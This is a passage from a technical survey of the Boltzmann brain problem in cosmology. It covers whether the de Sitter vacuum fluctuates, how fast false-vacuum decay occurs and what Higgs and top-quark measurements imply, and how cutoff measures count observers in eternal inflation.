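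In their scheme, inflation begins when a small lump of matter tunnels into an inflating region, by the process that Farhi, Guth and Guven proposed for making new universes. Albrecht later estimated that the lump needs a mass of at least 1.3 grams if inflation occurs at a typical energy. The exponent for such a lump is about 4 × 10^66, compared with 3 × 10^69 for a one-kilogram brain. The tunnelling adds only about 10^10 to the exponent. Inflation would therefore start far more often than human brains form, and each time it could produce a universe full of ordinary observers.

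This result depends on how light a brain can be. Carroll's minimum of one gram is less than the 1.3 grams of Albrecht's lump, which would make lone brains more common than new universes by a factor of about e^(10^66). No plausible number of observers per universe could make up for that. A light enough lump would restore inflation's advantage. Albrecht and Sorbo originally allowed lumps of two milligrams or less, but their approximations may fail for masses that small.

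The calculation also assumes that one quantum state can describe both the old de Sitter space and the new universe at once. In *Tuning, Ergodicity, Equilibrium and Cosmology* (2014), Albrecht explains that the two merge again into a single equilibrium when the new universe reaches its own heat death. Some physicists doubt that the tunnelling can occur. Ben Freivogel and colleagues studied a similar process in a space with a negative cosmological constant, where the quantum theory is better understood, and found that it violates unitarity. Albrecht replies that their method cannot describe processes that alter the boundary of space. If the tunnelling is impossible, the main alternative route into inflation has the odds that Dyson and colleagues calculated.

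Another puzzle is that equilibrium has no direction of time, so if universes often begin by inflating and end in heat death, they should do the reverse equally often. It is hard to see why the small fluctuations that start such a reversed history should favour one that ends in inflation. Albrecht acknowledges the problem but points out that a box of gas raises the same question. The gas is more likely to form a pile of dirt than a gold watch, even though both look much the same in the last stages of dissolving.

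Even if the reply succeeds, premise 3 survives. De Sitter space would still produce fluctuation observers, but new universes would produce more ordinary ones.

### Finite entropy and exact symmetry

Goheer, Kleban and Susskind, in *The Trouble with De Sitter Space*, found a conflict between finite entropy and the symmetry of de Sitter space. Ideal de Sitter space has no special places, so all observers' patches should be exactly alike. Symmetry operations shift the description from one patch to another. If the symmetry is exact, the effect of one of these operations decays as e^(−t), where t is the time in e-folds.

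Their proof compares a quantum state with the result of applying this operation to it. The overlap between the two, which is 1 if they are identical, starts below 1, then climbs to 1 and stays there as the operation weakens. But if the patch has separate energy levels, the overlap depends on phases that turn like clock hands, so it must keep returning close to its starting value. These requirements contradict each other, so either the entropy is infinite or the symmetry is only approximate.

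Goheer and colleagues find infinite entropy hard to believe, because up close the horizon is identical to a black hole's. The alternative is that the symmetry is only approximate, in which case its failures become important after about e^S, the recurrence time. They suggest that no space can behave like de Sitter space for longer than that, perhaps because the vacuum always decays first. This limit would not prevent fluctuation observers, because even in a single patch a one-kilogram brain takes only about e^(3 × 10^69) to form, a negligible fraction of the recurrence time of e^(10^122).

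Tom Banks, Willy Fischler and Sonia Paban have proposed that recurrences have no physical meaning, since no experiment in de Sitter space could last long enough to detect one. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* objects to applying this argument when listing the observers in a universe, because on its many-worlds view a fluctuation counts whether or not anyone could verify it.

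### A vacuum in which nothing happens

Boddy and colleagues deny that the de Sitter vacuum fluctuates. They use the many-worlds account of quantum mechanics, in which the quantum state completely describes reality and always evolves unitarily. When a physicist measures a particle that could be in either of two places, the state splits into two branches, each containing a version of the physicist who sees a different result.

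An isolated hydrogen atom in its ground state, the state of lowest energy, illustrates this argument. Its electron's state is a steady cloud, which gives the probability of finding the electron at each distance from the nucleus. If a physicist repeatedly measured the electron's position, resetting the atom each time, the results would vary. About once in two million trials, she would find the electron more than ten times as far out as its most likely distance. Her results would look like a record of a fluctuating electron. But if nobody measures the atom, only the overall phase of its state changes, which has no observable effect, so nothing about the atom fluctuates.

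The de Sitter vacuum is also a stationary state. It overlaps slightly with states that contain a brain, so a suitable measurement would have a tiny chance of finding one. *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* argues that this overlap does not produce brains when nothing makes the measurement. If that is right, it rules out Page's momentary brains as well as lasting ones.

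A measurement requires a device, but not a person. The device must start in a definite "ready" state and then leave a trace in its surroundings. This process raises entropy, so it cannot happen in a patch whose entropy is already at its maximum. A detector left in the patch would settle at the horizon's temperature and stop changing. By contrast, a black hole shrinks and heats up as it radiates, so a nearby detector would keep registering new particles.

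The molecules in a gas keep moving even when its temperature is steady, so Boddy and colleagues accept that the patch's steady temperature does not show whether it fluctuates. They instead examine the full vacuum state, in which each wave inside the horizon is paired with a matching wave outside. Because the two sides cannot interact, nothing disturbs the pairing, and Boddy and colleagues conclude that the patch has no hidden motion.

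Our universe is not yet in this state, but it should approach it as disturbances leave through the horizon. For fields with heavy particles, the disturbances shrink by a factor of e about every 12 billion years. Even if black holes keep a patch active for 10^100 years, a lasting brain is unlikely to form in that time, since Carroll estimates that one would take 10^(10^66) years to appear in a single patch. The proofs cover only fields with massive particles, because massless fields are harder to treat. Boddy and colleagues use a massive field as a stand-in for gravity.

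### Objections to the quiet vacuum

Cosmologists usually trace galaxies back to quantum fluctuations during inflation, when space was almost de Sitter. If nothing happens in a vacuum, it is unclear how galaxies began. Boddy and colleagues answer that the vacuum held all possible patterns of density at once during inflation. When inflation ended, its energy turned into hot particles, which acted as a measuring device. The state then split into branches with different patterns, and the usual predictions still hold. The far future has no such burst of heat, so the state would not split in this way.

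A harder objection concerns what counts as an event. The decoherent histories approach describes a quantum system through alternative sequences of events, called histories, and gives them ordinary probabilities if they do not interfere. Seth Lloyd applied it to an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, in its ground state. In one acceptable set of histories, the oscillator stays in that state forever. But the N lowest energy levels can also be combined into N states, each of which turns into the next after 1/N of a period, and the ground state is an equal combination of all N. Histories that follow these states form an equally acceptable set, and in every one of them the weight swings back and forth.

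By the same method, one could describe the de Sitter vacuum through histories in which brains form. *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* accepts this, but argues that a history's consistency does not establish that its events really happen. It conjectures that the test is whether an object leaves records in an environment that we can identify from the laws of physics alone. It also suggests that the burden of proof now lies with those who think Boltzmann brains are common, partly because such brains are a defect in a theory. That reason is weak, because a theory may predict such brains even if it would be better without them.

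A stationary state can contain a kind of time. If one part of it serves as a clock, the rest may look different at each clock reading, although the whole never changes. Boddy and colleagues acknowledge that many brains would then exist at every moment. They add that this would also be true of empty space without a cosmological constant, contrary to the usual view that the horizon's heat produces fluctuations.

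Other accounts of quantum mechanics may give different answers. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions, which can change even while the quantum state stays the same. Boddy and colleagues cite recent work arguing that a Bohmian universe could nevertheless avoid Boltzmann brains. In collapse theories, such as that of Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber, quantum states occasionally collapse at random without any measurement. A thermal patch would then probably have real fluctuations, although nobody has fully worked out such a theory for de Sitter space.

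### Where the fluctuations return

A patch of de Sitter space can settle into the quiet vacuum only if disturbances can leave it permanently. In ordinary quantum field theory, they do so by crossing the horizon. If the patch is closed, as Dyson and colleagues assumed, the horizon stores them and eventually sends them back. Boddy and colleagues concede that recurrences and Boltzmann brains would then occur. A finite system has a stationary lowest-energy state, but a patch that starts in any other state cannot settle into it permanently.

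How well the patch can settle depends on d, the number of states in the surroundings. Under reasonable assumptions, the leftover variations in the patch's state have a typical size of about 1/√d, which is tiny if d is large but zero only if d is infinite.

Our vacuum might also be one of several with different energies. A vacuum with zero energy would have no horizon to limit its entropy, so the full theory could have infinitely many states. If such a vacuum exists, Boddy and colleagues expect fluctuations to die out even in ours. But our vacuum could then decay, so dark energy would not be constant forever.

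| Theory | Number of states | Fluctuations under many worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum fields in de Sitter space, patch not closed | Infinite | Die out |
| Closed patch, only one vacuum | Finite | Continue |
| Closed patch, several vacua, all with positive energy | Finite | Continue |
| Closed patch, at least one vacuum with zero energy | Infinite | Die out |

### Two other doubts about the horizon's heat

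Gott argues that how real the horizon's radiation is depends on the observer. Each observer has her own horizon, so observers moving relative to one another detect different photons. Similarly, in space without a cosmological constant, an accelerating detector registers heat but a coasting one does not. Gott concludes that the only real particles are those that a material detector draws out of the vacuum. On this view, he could not be a Boltzmann brain, though he might see one form from the horizon's heat.

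This fits well with the stationary vacuum, in which nothing happens without a detector. But it does not cover every brain. Observers who disagree about where a detector's energy came from still agree on whether it clicked, and they should also agree on whether a lasting one-kilogram object exists. Gott accepts that quantum tunnelling could make brains that are real for everyone, but he argues that tunnelling into new inflating regions would add ordinary observers infinitely faster. His argument requires a way to compare infinite numbers.

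In 2017, Gia Dvali, César Gómez and Sebastian Zell instead questioned how long the classical description of de Sitter space lasts. They treat the space as a collection of roughly 10^122 gravitons acting together. In their model, collisions between gravitons produce the horizon's radiation and gradually deplete the collection. It loses about one graviton per e-fold, so the classical description fails after roughly 10^122 e-folds, or 10^132 years. Dvali and colleagues take this as evidence against a true cosmological constant.

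Their date depends on the graviton model, and no one knows what would happen afterwards. If the limit is right, a single patch would almost certainly never produce a brain. But the limit would come too late to prevent brains in a comoving volume, where the expected wait for a one-kilogram brain is only about 2 × 10^79 years.

### A universe that repeats exactly

In May 2026 Carroll, Nadiia Diachenko and Saakshi Dulani returned to the case that the stationary-vacuum argument does not cover, in which the universe has a finite number of states. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* describes a universe of this kind that repeats before Boltzmann brains can outnumber ordinary observers.

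Clock hands that turn once every two, three and four hours all return to their starting positions after 12 hours. In the same way, if the gaps between all the energy levels are whole multiples of one small energy, the universe returns exactly to its starting state after a time equal to Planck's constant divided by that energy. The universe follows one closed loop and never visits most of the states that would otherwise be open to it. If it starts with very low entropy, it returns to that state once every period, without a huge chance fluctuation.

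The three physicists simulated a system of 111 states, divided into groups of 1, 10 and 100. The energies were random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and the system started in the group of one. In each cycle, its entropy rose quickly and stayed near the maximum most of the time, with only small dips, before falling back to its starting value. They interpret each deep fall as a big crunch that leads into a new big bang. Entropy rises in both directions from that point, so observers on either side would call it their past.

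Ordinary observers can remain the majority only if the period is at most about e^(10^66), in any unit of time. The lower limit is about 10^10 years, assuming the small energy is no greater than that of a photon whose wavelength equals the width of the horizon. Without any special arrangement of the energies, the period could be as long as e^(10^122).

Repetition alone is easy to arrange, because any finite list of energies comes very close to being multiples of some tiny enough unit. A short period is much harder, because it needs a larger unit and therefore fewer possible levels. Unless the energies are absurdly high, e^(10^122) states would have to share at most about e^(10^66) levels. The 2026 paper suggests that large symmetries could give so many states the same energy. Its model also needs a specially chosen low-entropy start, and nobody has shown how ordinary space would emerge from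 the model. Carroll and his colleagues say they have no idea why the energies or the start should be so special. The model shows that a finite number of states does not by itself make Boltzmann brains the majority, but it gives no reason to think our universe works this way.

### How many states a patch has

Under many worlds, then, premise 3 depends on how many states a causal patch has. The entropy of its horizon suggests about e^(3 × 10^122) states, but Goheer and colleagues point out that finite entropy does not require a finite number of states. Entropy depends on how many states a system is likely to occupy at its temperature. A warm oscillator has infinitely many energy levels, but its entropy is finite because it is very unlikely to occupy the high ones.

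The same oscillator shows that having infinitely many states does not by itself prevent recurrences, since its motion repeats every period. A quiet vacuum needs infinitely many states at energies the patch can reach, so that disturbances can spread among them and never return. If the patch has only finitely many such states, its energy levels are discrete and fluctuations continue.

No experiment could tell these cases apart by looking for gaps between the levels. The gaps would be about e^(−S), and detecting a gap takes a time inversely proportional to its size, so the measurement would take about as long as a recurrence. The answer will have to come from a quantum theory of gravity that works in de Sitter space, which physicists do not yet have.

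## Vacuum decay: how long the de Sitter epoch could last

Even if de Sitter space produces fluctuation observers, they will stay rare if the de Sitter epoch ends soon enough. Premise 4 assumes that the epoch lasts too long for them to stay rare. The premise could fail if our vacuum decays into a state of lower energy, and the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that it may. How soon the vacuum must decay to keep fluctuation observers rare depends on where we count observers. In a growing comoving volume, the decay must happen within roughly 20 billion years, while in a single causal patch it can take vastly longer.

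### How a vacuum decays

A field can rest in a valley of its potential even if a deeper valley lies beyond the next hill. Physicists call the higher valley a false vacuum. The field lacks the energy to climb the hill, but in a small region it can cross by quantum tunnelling, forming a bubble of the lower-energy vacuum.

Forming a bubble of the new vacuum releases energy from its interior but takes energy to make its wall. If ε is the difference in energy density between the two vacua and σ is the wall's energy per unit of area, a bubble of radius r has total energy 4πr^2σ − 4πr^3ε/3. Tunnelling conserves energy, so the bubble appears at the radius where the two terms cancel, r = 3σ/ε. The wall then accelerates outwards to almost the speed of light. If the new vacuum has negative energy, space inside the bubble soon collapses in a crunch. Page notes that nobody would see the wall coming, and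 that it would probably destroy a brain before any pain signal arrived.

The number of bubbles that form per unit of volume and time is

Γ = A e^(−B).

The prefactor A sets the units, and B, called the action, measures how hard the barrier is to cross. For a thin wall, Freivogel and Lippert give B = 27π^2σ^4/(2ε^3), in units where ħ and the speed of light are 1, so doubling σ makes B sixteen times larger. If σ is large enough, gravity also hinders the tunnelling, and the vacuum can last for nearly the recurrence time of e^(10^122) years. String theory suggests that no de Sitter vacuum lasts longer than that, but observable low-energy physics does not rule out a lifetime close to this limit.

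### The race with expansion

Even a wall moving at the speed of light cannot overtake everything in exponentially expanding space. It eventually reaches only the places that were within the horizon distance, 1/H in these units, when the bubble formed. Each bubble therefore claims a region whose volume at that moment was (4π/3)/H^3. An e-fold lasts for a time 1/H, so the rate at which the old vacuum loses volume, per e-fold, is

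κ = 4πΓ/(3H^4).

Expansion multiplies volumes by e^3 each e-fold, so after N e-folds the volume still in the old vacuum is proportional to e^((3 − κ)N). If κ is less than 3, this volume grows forever, even though a bubble will almost certainly reach any particular place eventually. If κ is 0.3, a typical place survives for 58 billion years, but the total volume of old vacuum grows about 15-fold every e-fold.

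The threshold is κ = 3, or Γ = 9H^4/(4π), which is about 0.72H^4. For an e-folding time of 17.5 billion years, this rate is one bubble every 19 billion years in a cube 19 billion light-years across.

### Page's 20 billion years

Page (2006), in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, applied this threshold to the Boltzmann brain problem by counting observers in a comoving volume. If κ is below 3, the old vacuum in that volume occupies an infinite amount of spacetime, so fluctuation observers would outnumber ordinary ones without limit. Page concluded that our vacuum must decay at the threshold rate or faster.

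He had previously allowed the universe about 10^60 years, assuming it would end everywhere at once. Random decay has to be much faster, because the regions that survive keep expanding and producing brains.

The probability that a place survives until a given time is e^(−ΓV), where V is the volume of spacetime from which a bubble could have reached it. This volume was small when the universe was young. At the threshold rate, and with the slowest expansion that the data of 2006 allowed, our surroundings had a 96 percent chance of surviving until now. The risk of destruction is now about one in a billion per century, and it will rise roughly 15-fold as the expansion approaches its exponential form. Page calculated that the current risk amounts to an average of seven deaths per century, although a bubble would actually kill either everyone or no one.

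The half-life of our universe, counted from today, would then be at most 19 billion years. With an e-fold time of 17.5 billion years, the maximum is about 18 billion. The decay rate also has an upper limit, because much faster decay would probably have destroyed us by now. Page suggested that the rate is at most about a thousand times the threshold. At that rate, the half-life would be only 86 million years, and it would be surprising that we had appeared so late.

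### When decay need only come before the first brain

A causal patch does not keep growing, so all that matters is whether a decay bubble or a Boltzmann brain forms first. If bubbles form much sooner on average, a typical patch never contains a brain. Freivogel and Lippert think the two waiting times are unlikely to be close, because both are exponentials of huge numbers.

Some ways of counting observers across a multiverse lead to the same weaker condition. Inflation keeps making new universes there, and new ordinary observers keep appearing in them, so slow decay is less of a problem. However, *Vacua Morghulis* (2016) explains that the condition must then hold for every vacuum that can produce brains, not only ours.

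In *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains*, Olum, Upadhyay and Vilenkin (2021) argue that small black holes are enough to suppress Boltzmann brains under one of these counting schemes. Fluctuations in de Sitter space should produce black holes, and any path that falls into one ends there, so they count this as a loss of volume from the vacuum. The lightest holes have about the Planck mass, 2 × 10^-5 grams, and an exponent of about 6 × 10^61. They therefore form far more often than one-kilogram brains, whose exponent is 3 × 10^69. The argument would fail for a conscious computer weighing 0.2 micrograms, or for momentary brains if those count. The holes do not shorten the de Sitter epoch, because they evaporate almost at once and leave empty space.

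### The lifetimes of string theory's vacua

Freivogel and Lippert tested the weaker condition on the de Sitter vacua that Kallosh, Linde and two colleagues constructed in 2003. The construction starts with a negative-energy vacuum kept stable by supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between matter particles and force-carrying particles. Objects called antibranes, at the bottom of a deep "throat" in the extra dimensions of space, then break the supersymmetry and raise the vacuum's energy slightly above zero. Since the break can be extremely slight, one might expect these vacua to be almost perfectly stable.

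However, the throat also reduces the bubble wall's energy σ. If its depth reduces the energy difference ε by a factor h, it reduces σ by h^(3/4). Both σ^4 and ε^3 then fall by h^3, so their ratio, and therefore B, does not change, and a deeper throat does not make the vacuum last longer.

The lifetime then depends mainly on the fields threaded through the extra dimensions. The shape of those dimensions limits the fields through a whole number called the Euler number, χ, so B can be at most about 4 × 10^-10 χ^5. The largest known χ is about a million. Freivogel and Lippert assumed that χ never exceeds two million, which limits the lifetime to about e^(10^22) e-folds. They estimated the wait for a brain in a suitable vacuum at e^(10^40), where the 40 is uncertain by ±20. At the central value, decay comes first by a wide margin, but only because nobody has found a much larger χ. Decay would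 also come before momentary brains in our own vacuum, unless χ could reach about 20 billion.

Freivogel and Lippert warn that other constructions might last much longer. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* also finds that these vacua decay faster than brains are expected to form, but not faster than its most pessimistic upper limit on the rate of brain formation. A lifetime of e^(10^22) e-folds is still far too long to meet Page's condition.

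The 2019 conjecture that restricts our de Sitter epoch to about 140 e-folds would set a much tighter limit. Guleryuz (2026), in *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship*, shows that its effect depends on how one applies it. If the limit applies to the average lifetime at a single place, the decay rate can still be 420 times lower than Page's threshold, and the old vacuum keeps growing. If it applies to every part of the region that grows from one patch, the vacuum must decay at about Page's threshold or faster. In that case the conjecture would support Page's conclusion without reference to observers, but physicists still debate whether it is true.

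### What the Higgs boson and the top quark imply

The Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, has a value of 246 billion electronvolts (GeV) throughout space. At much larger values, its energy depends on λ, the strength of the field's interaction with itself. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, makes λ fall as the field's value rises, and with the measured particle masses, λ becomes negative above about 10^10 GeV. The field would then have lower-energy states to tunnel into.

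For this tunnelling, B = 8π^2/(3|λ|). The relevant λ is roughly −0.01, so B is about 2,600. If λ were −0.011, B would fall by about 240 and the decay rate would rise by a factor of more than 10^100. Small errors in the measured masses therefore change the lifetime enormously.

For a Higgs mass of 125.20 GeV and a top mass of 172.57 GeV, Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, calculated a rate of 10^-871 bubbles per billion years per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light-years). At this rate, a typical place in the de Sitter epoch would survive for about 10^877 years. Together, the uncertainties in the two masses and in the strength of the strong nuclear force give a range of roughly 10^600 to 10^1300 years.

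*Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) gave a lifetime of only 10^161 years, with a lower limit of 10^65 years at 95 percent confidence. Most of the difference arises because the paper defines the lifetime as the time T in which one bubble should form in a cube T light-years across. The newer rate gives 10^227 years on that definition. Small changes in the measured inputs can account for the rest. Even with the lower limit of 10^65 years, a typical place in de Sitter space would survive for more than 10^228 years.

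The vacuum might also be completely stable. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) reports that this requires a top quark mass below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV, if no unknown particles affect the result. An average of measurements gives 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, close enough that stability remains possible, while another analysis puts the mass about 2.6σ above the bound. The most precise measurements determine a parameter in computer simulations of collisions, and physicists disagree about how to convert it into the mass needed for the stability calculation. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also concludes that the data cannot yet exclude stability. According to *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Hiller, Höhne and colleagues, 2024), making the uncertainties in the top quark mass and the strength of the strong force two to three times smaller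 would settle the question at 5σ.

All these figures assume that the known particles and forces determine the Higgs field's energy up to extremely high energies. *False vacuum decay* (2022) cautions that unknown physics at those energies can always speed up the decay.

### Whether the Higgs could save us

If the central estimate is right, the Higgs field easily satisfies the weaker condition, because a patch would decay after about 10^877 years, while a lasting brain would take at least 10^(10^66) years to form there. But the decay rate is about 10^867 times too slow to meet Page's stronger condition. A one-kilogram brain should appear in a comoving volume after about 2 × 10^79 years, when hardly any of the old vacuum will have decayed.

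| Case | Typical survival at one place | Does the old vacuum stop growing? | Does one patch decay before a lasting brain forms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page's threshold | 6 billion years | Yes | Yes |
| Higgs field, central estimate | 10^877 years | No | Yes |
| String vacuum at Freivogel and Lippert's limit | e^(10^22) e-folds | No | Yes |
| Vacuum that lasts for the recurrence time | e^(10^122) years | No | No |

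Boddy and Carroll (2013), in *Can the Higgs Boson Save Us From the Menace of the Boltzmann Brains?*, looked for an answer that would not depend on how we count observers. They found that the Higgs field would decay at Page's threshold if the top quark had a mass of about 178 GeV. This was 5.6σ above the accepted value, but they could not dismiss it because a different method had given 176.7 GeV with an error of nearly 4 GeV. The current average of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV makes a mass of 178 GeV very unlikely.

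Without such a heavy top quark, decay of the Higgs vacuum keeps Boltzmann brains from outnumbering ordinary observers only if we count within a causal patch and the new vacuum has negative energy. The patch then ends in a crunch soon after the bubble arrives. If the new vacuum had zero energy, the patch would become infinite, and Boddy and Carroll find that the brains would again outnumber ordinary observers. If its energy were positive, the field could tunnel back and forth forever. A negative value is by far the most likely, since the other two would need a delicate coincidence or an unknown symmetry.

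Boddy and Carroll also found that the multiverse schemes can lose their advantage in a single universe. If that universe never inflated, the scheme used by Olum and colleagues gives Page's threshold again, because no new ordinary observers appear to offset the Boltzmann brains.

### Nomura's objection to the usual condition

The weaker condition depends on how often Boltzmann brains form. Nomura (2015) argues in *A Note on Boltzmann Brains* that the usual comparison of the vacuum to a warm gas gives the wrong rate. In Nomura's picture, the heat comes from about e^(10^122) microscopic states of the vacuum that all look like the same empty space. A detector responds to these states as if it were in a warm gas, but no such gas exists without a detector.

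Brains would therefore form at a rate set by the unknown behaviour of these microscopic states. If that behaviour cannot support thought (Nomura's "spacetime cannot think"), brains can form only after the vacuum happens to produce ordinary matter, which may take about the recurrence time. Our vacuum would then only need to decay before the recurrence time, as string theory already suggests it will.

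This resembles the argument that nothing happens in a stationary vacuum, but Nomura's vacuum keeps changing at the microscopic level. The proposal depends on a theory of those changes that nobody has. It also does not solve Page's problem if brains form at all, since even one brain per recurrence time adds up to infinitely many in a volume that grows forever.

### Whether we may infer a decay rate this way

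Page inferred fast decay from the order in our observations, without direct evidence of the decay itself. The inference has some basis, because if a theory predicts that nearly all observations are disordered, our orderly ones count against it, as any improbable data would.

They do not show which part of the theory is wrong, however. Page suggests that dark energy may be fading, or that a comoving volume may be the wrong place to count observers if space is infinite. Inflation might also begin again in the far future and produce endless ordinary observers. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* adds that the constants of nature might drift until brains can no longer form, or that quantum field theory might not apply to brains.

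Fast decay also needs an unexplained coincidence, because the rate must fall within a range spanning a factor of about a thousand. The need for observers can explain why the rate is not higher, but not why it is not lower, since ordinary observers could live just as well in a vacuum that decayed too slowly. In one string-theory model, the allowed range would fix the mass of the gravitino, a hypothetical partner of the graviton, to within about 0.6 percent. *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe* (2009) acknowledges that nothing explains such fine-tuning. *Vacua Morghulis* raises a related difficulty for the weaker condition. Low-energy physics determines whether brains can form, while high-energy physics determines the tunnelling rate, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be linked.

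This kind of inference is more convincing when an independent calculation or measurement could contradict it. Freivogel and Lippert could have found string vacua that last long enough for Boltzmann brains to form, but within their assumptions they did not. The Higgs field provided a similar test of Page's faster decay rate, and the top quark turned out to be too light to make the vacuum decay that quickly. An undiscovered particle could still make our vacuum decay within 20 billion years, but the Boltzmann brain argument is currently the only reason to expect that.

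## Counting observers in an infinite future

Page's case for a vacuum that decays within 20 billion years depends on counting observers in one comoving volume. If there are infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many produced by fluctuations, other ways of counting can give the opposite answer. Cosmologists call the problem of choosing how to count the measure problem. Philosophers face a similar problem when they try to add up the value of infinitely many lives.

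### Why two infinite totals have no ratio

In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the fraction of odd numbers among the first N whole numbers approaches 1/2 as N grows. *Eternal inflation and its implications* rearranges the list so that two odd numbers come before each even one: 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on. Every number still appears exactly once, but the odd fraction now approaches 2/3. Other arrangements give any fraction from 0 to 1, so the odd fraction is undefined without a chosen order.

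The order of counting makes no difference if one total is finite and the other is infinite. Suppose a list contains a million odd numbers and infinitely many even ones. However we arrange it, the last odd number eventually appears, and after that the fraction of odd numbers falls towards zero. A single comoving volume in eternal de Sitter space is like this list. Its ordinary observers stop appearing when the free energy runs out, while fluctuation observers keep forming, so the ordinary share goes to zero in any order.

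If space is infinite, there are infinitely many such volumes. We could keep ordinary observers in the majority by counting all those in ten new volumes before counting each fluctuation observer. But if every volume has much the same history, it seems more natural to count volume by volume, and then fluctuation observers are again the majority.

### How eternal inflation changes the count

The inflation that probably began our universe may never have stopped everywhere. In many models, a high-energy false vacuum drives inflation and expands faster than it decays, so its total volume keeps growing. The regions that decay become pocket universes, each with its own big bang. Some of them produce ordinary observers and then enter a de Sitter epoch, in which fluctuations produce observers. Because new pockets form forever, the numbers of ordinary observers and fluctuation observers are both infinite.

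Guth and Vanchurin (2011) note in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* that inflation seems to be eternal in this way in almost all models. But nobody has observed another pocket universe, and Janssen (2026) stresses in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* that the whole collection is a hypothesis.

Our future might also lead to eternal inflation. A de Sitter vacuum can occasionally tunnel up into a high-energy state that inflates. If this happens, even a single comoving volume eventually contains infinitely many ordinary observers.

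Pocket universes have no natural order in which to count them. Many form too far apart for light to pass between them, so observers moving differently can disagree about which formed first. *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) adds that eternally inflating space lacks the kind of symmetry that would single out one way of counting.

Cosmologists therefore need a measure, a rule for comparing two infinite numbers of events. Guth and Vanchurin point out that without one, a theory could only separate possible events from impossible ones, since everything possible happens infinitely often.

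Many measures use a cutoff in time, a method Guth and Vanchurin describe. Physicists imagine particles, each carrying a clock, spread through a finite patch of inflating space. They follow each particle until its clock reaches a chosen time, then count both kinds of event in the region the particles have swept out. As they move the cutoff later and later, they look for the value that the ratio of the two counts approaches. This value should not depend on the starting patch, but it depends enormously on the choice of clock.

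### The proper-time cutoff

The obvious cutoff is a fixed proper time, meaning time as an ordinary clock measures it. Because inflating space grows so fast, nearly all the pocket universes before any such cutoff have only just formed. Gott takes one e-fold of inflation to last 10^-34 seconds. Volumes grow about 20-fold in that time, and so does the number of new pockets. Universes one second younger than ours are therefore e^(3 × 10^34) times as common as universes of our age. *Inflation* compares the result to "an incredibly youth-dominated society".

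This way of counting seems to solve the Boltzmann brain problem. For every universe old enough to contain a brain that forms ten billion years from now, there are about e^(10^52) universes as young as ours. But the same reasoning makes it extremely unlikely that we would exist as late as we do, which is called the youngness paradox. Gott notes that, by this reasoning, he should expect to be the first member of his species, in a universe where intelligent life appeared very early. Instead he was born some 200,000 years after his species appeared and 13.7 billion years after the big bang.

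The paradox leads to a testable prediction. Younger universes are hotter, and *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) calculates that we should almost certainly see a microwave background warmer than the observed 2.7 kelvin. Observers might be rarer at such early times, but *Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse* (2011) argues that this is unlikely to make up for so large a difference in volume.

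The proper-time cutoff does not even remove fluctuation observers. When our universe was about 15 million years old, its background radiation was at room temperature, around 300 kelvin. At that temperature, a 100-kilogram object would fluctuate into existence at a rate of roughly e^(-10^40). Ordinary observers need stars, which took perhaps a hundred million years to form. Because the fluctuations can occur 85 million years earlier, the cutoff favors them by a factor of e^(8 × 10^49), which far outweighs their rarity. Most observers would therefore be the "Boltzmann babies" of the 2007 paper's title, formed by chance in very young universes.

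That paper tries several modifications of the measure and finds no simple one that agrees with observation. Andrei Linde's "stationary" version avoids the youngness paradox, but it favours universes whose early variations in density were extremely large or extremely small, whereas ours were moderate. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) argues that a method with errors as large as those of the proper-time cutoff cannot be trusted for any prediction.

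### The scale-factor cutoff

The scale-factor cutoff measures time in e-folds instead of seconds, so each clock advances by one unit when the space around it has grown by a factor of e. We can also picture the clocks as dust particles and stop counting observers wherever the dust has thinned to a chosen density.

An e-fold of expansion takes 10^-34 seconds in inflating space and 17.5 billion years in our de Sitter epoch, but volume grows about 20-fold in both cases. Universes one e-fold younger than ours are therefore only about 20 times as common, and those one second younger are hardly more common at all. The greater number of younger universes cancels the growth in volume of each universe, so objects that form at the same density early and late get the same weight.

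In 2008 Andrea De Simone and five colleagues, including Linde and Alan Guth, used this cutoff to compare the two kinds of observer in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*. They considered many vacua that can tunnel into one another. Let κ be the rate at which a vacuum decays and β the rate at which it produces fluctuated brains, both per e-fold in a region the size of its horizon. Let s be the vacuum's share of the total volume.

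After a long time, the inflating vacua settle into fixed proportions. Their total volume then grows as e^((3 − q)t), where t is the number of e-folds. The tiny number q allows for volume lost to vacua that never inflate again. Up to the cutoff, the number of fluctuated brains in one vacuum is roughly

βs e^((3 − q)t).

Ordinary observers live only in the aftermath of a big bang, so their number depends on how often new pockets of that vacuum form. Since the vacuum's share of the volume is steady, new pockets must replace what decay removes. They form at a rate of (κ − q)s, which is nearly κs because q is usually far smaller than κ. The number of ordinary observers is therefore roughly

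κs e^((3 − q)t).

Dividing the first expression by the second gives

fluctuation observers / ordinary observers ≈ β/κ.

The result is finite, and ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains if the vacuum decays faster than it produces such brains. The formula omits the number of ordinary observers in each pocket because the exponents in β are so large that De Simone and colleagues ignore any factor between e^(-10^14) and e^(10^14). They mention an estimate that life might arise in a region like the observable universe with a probability of only 10^-1000, which is well within that range.

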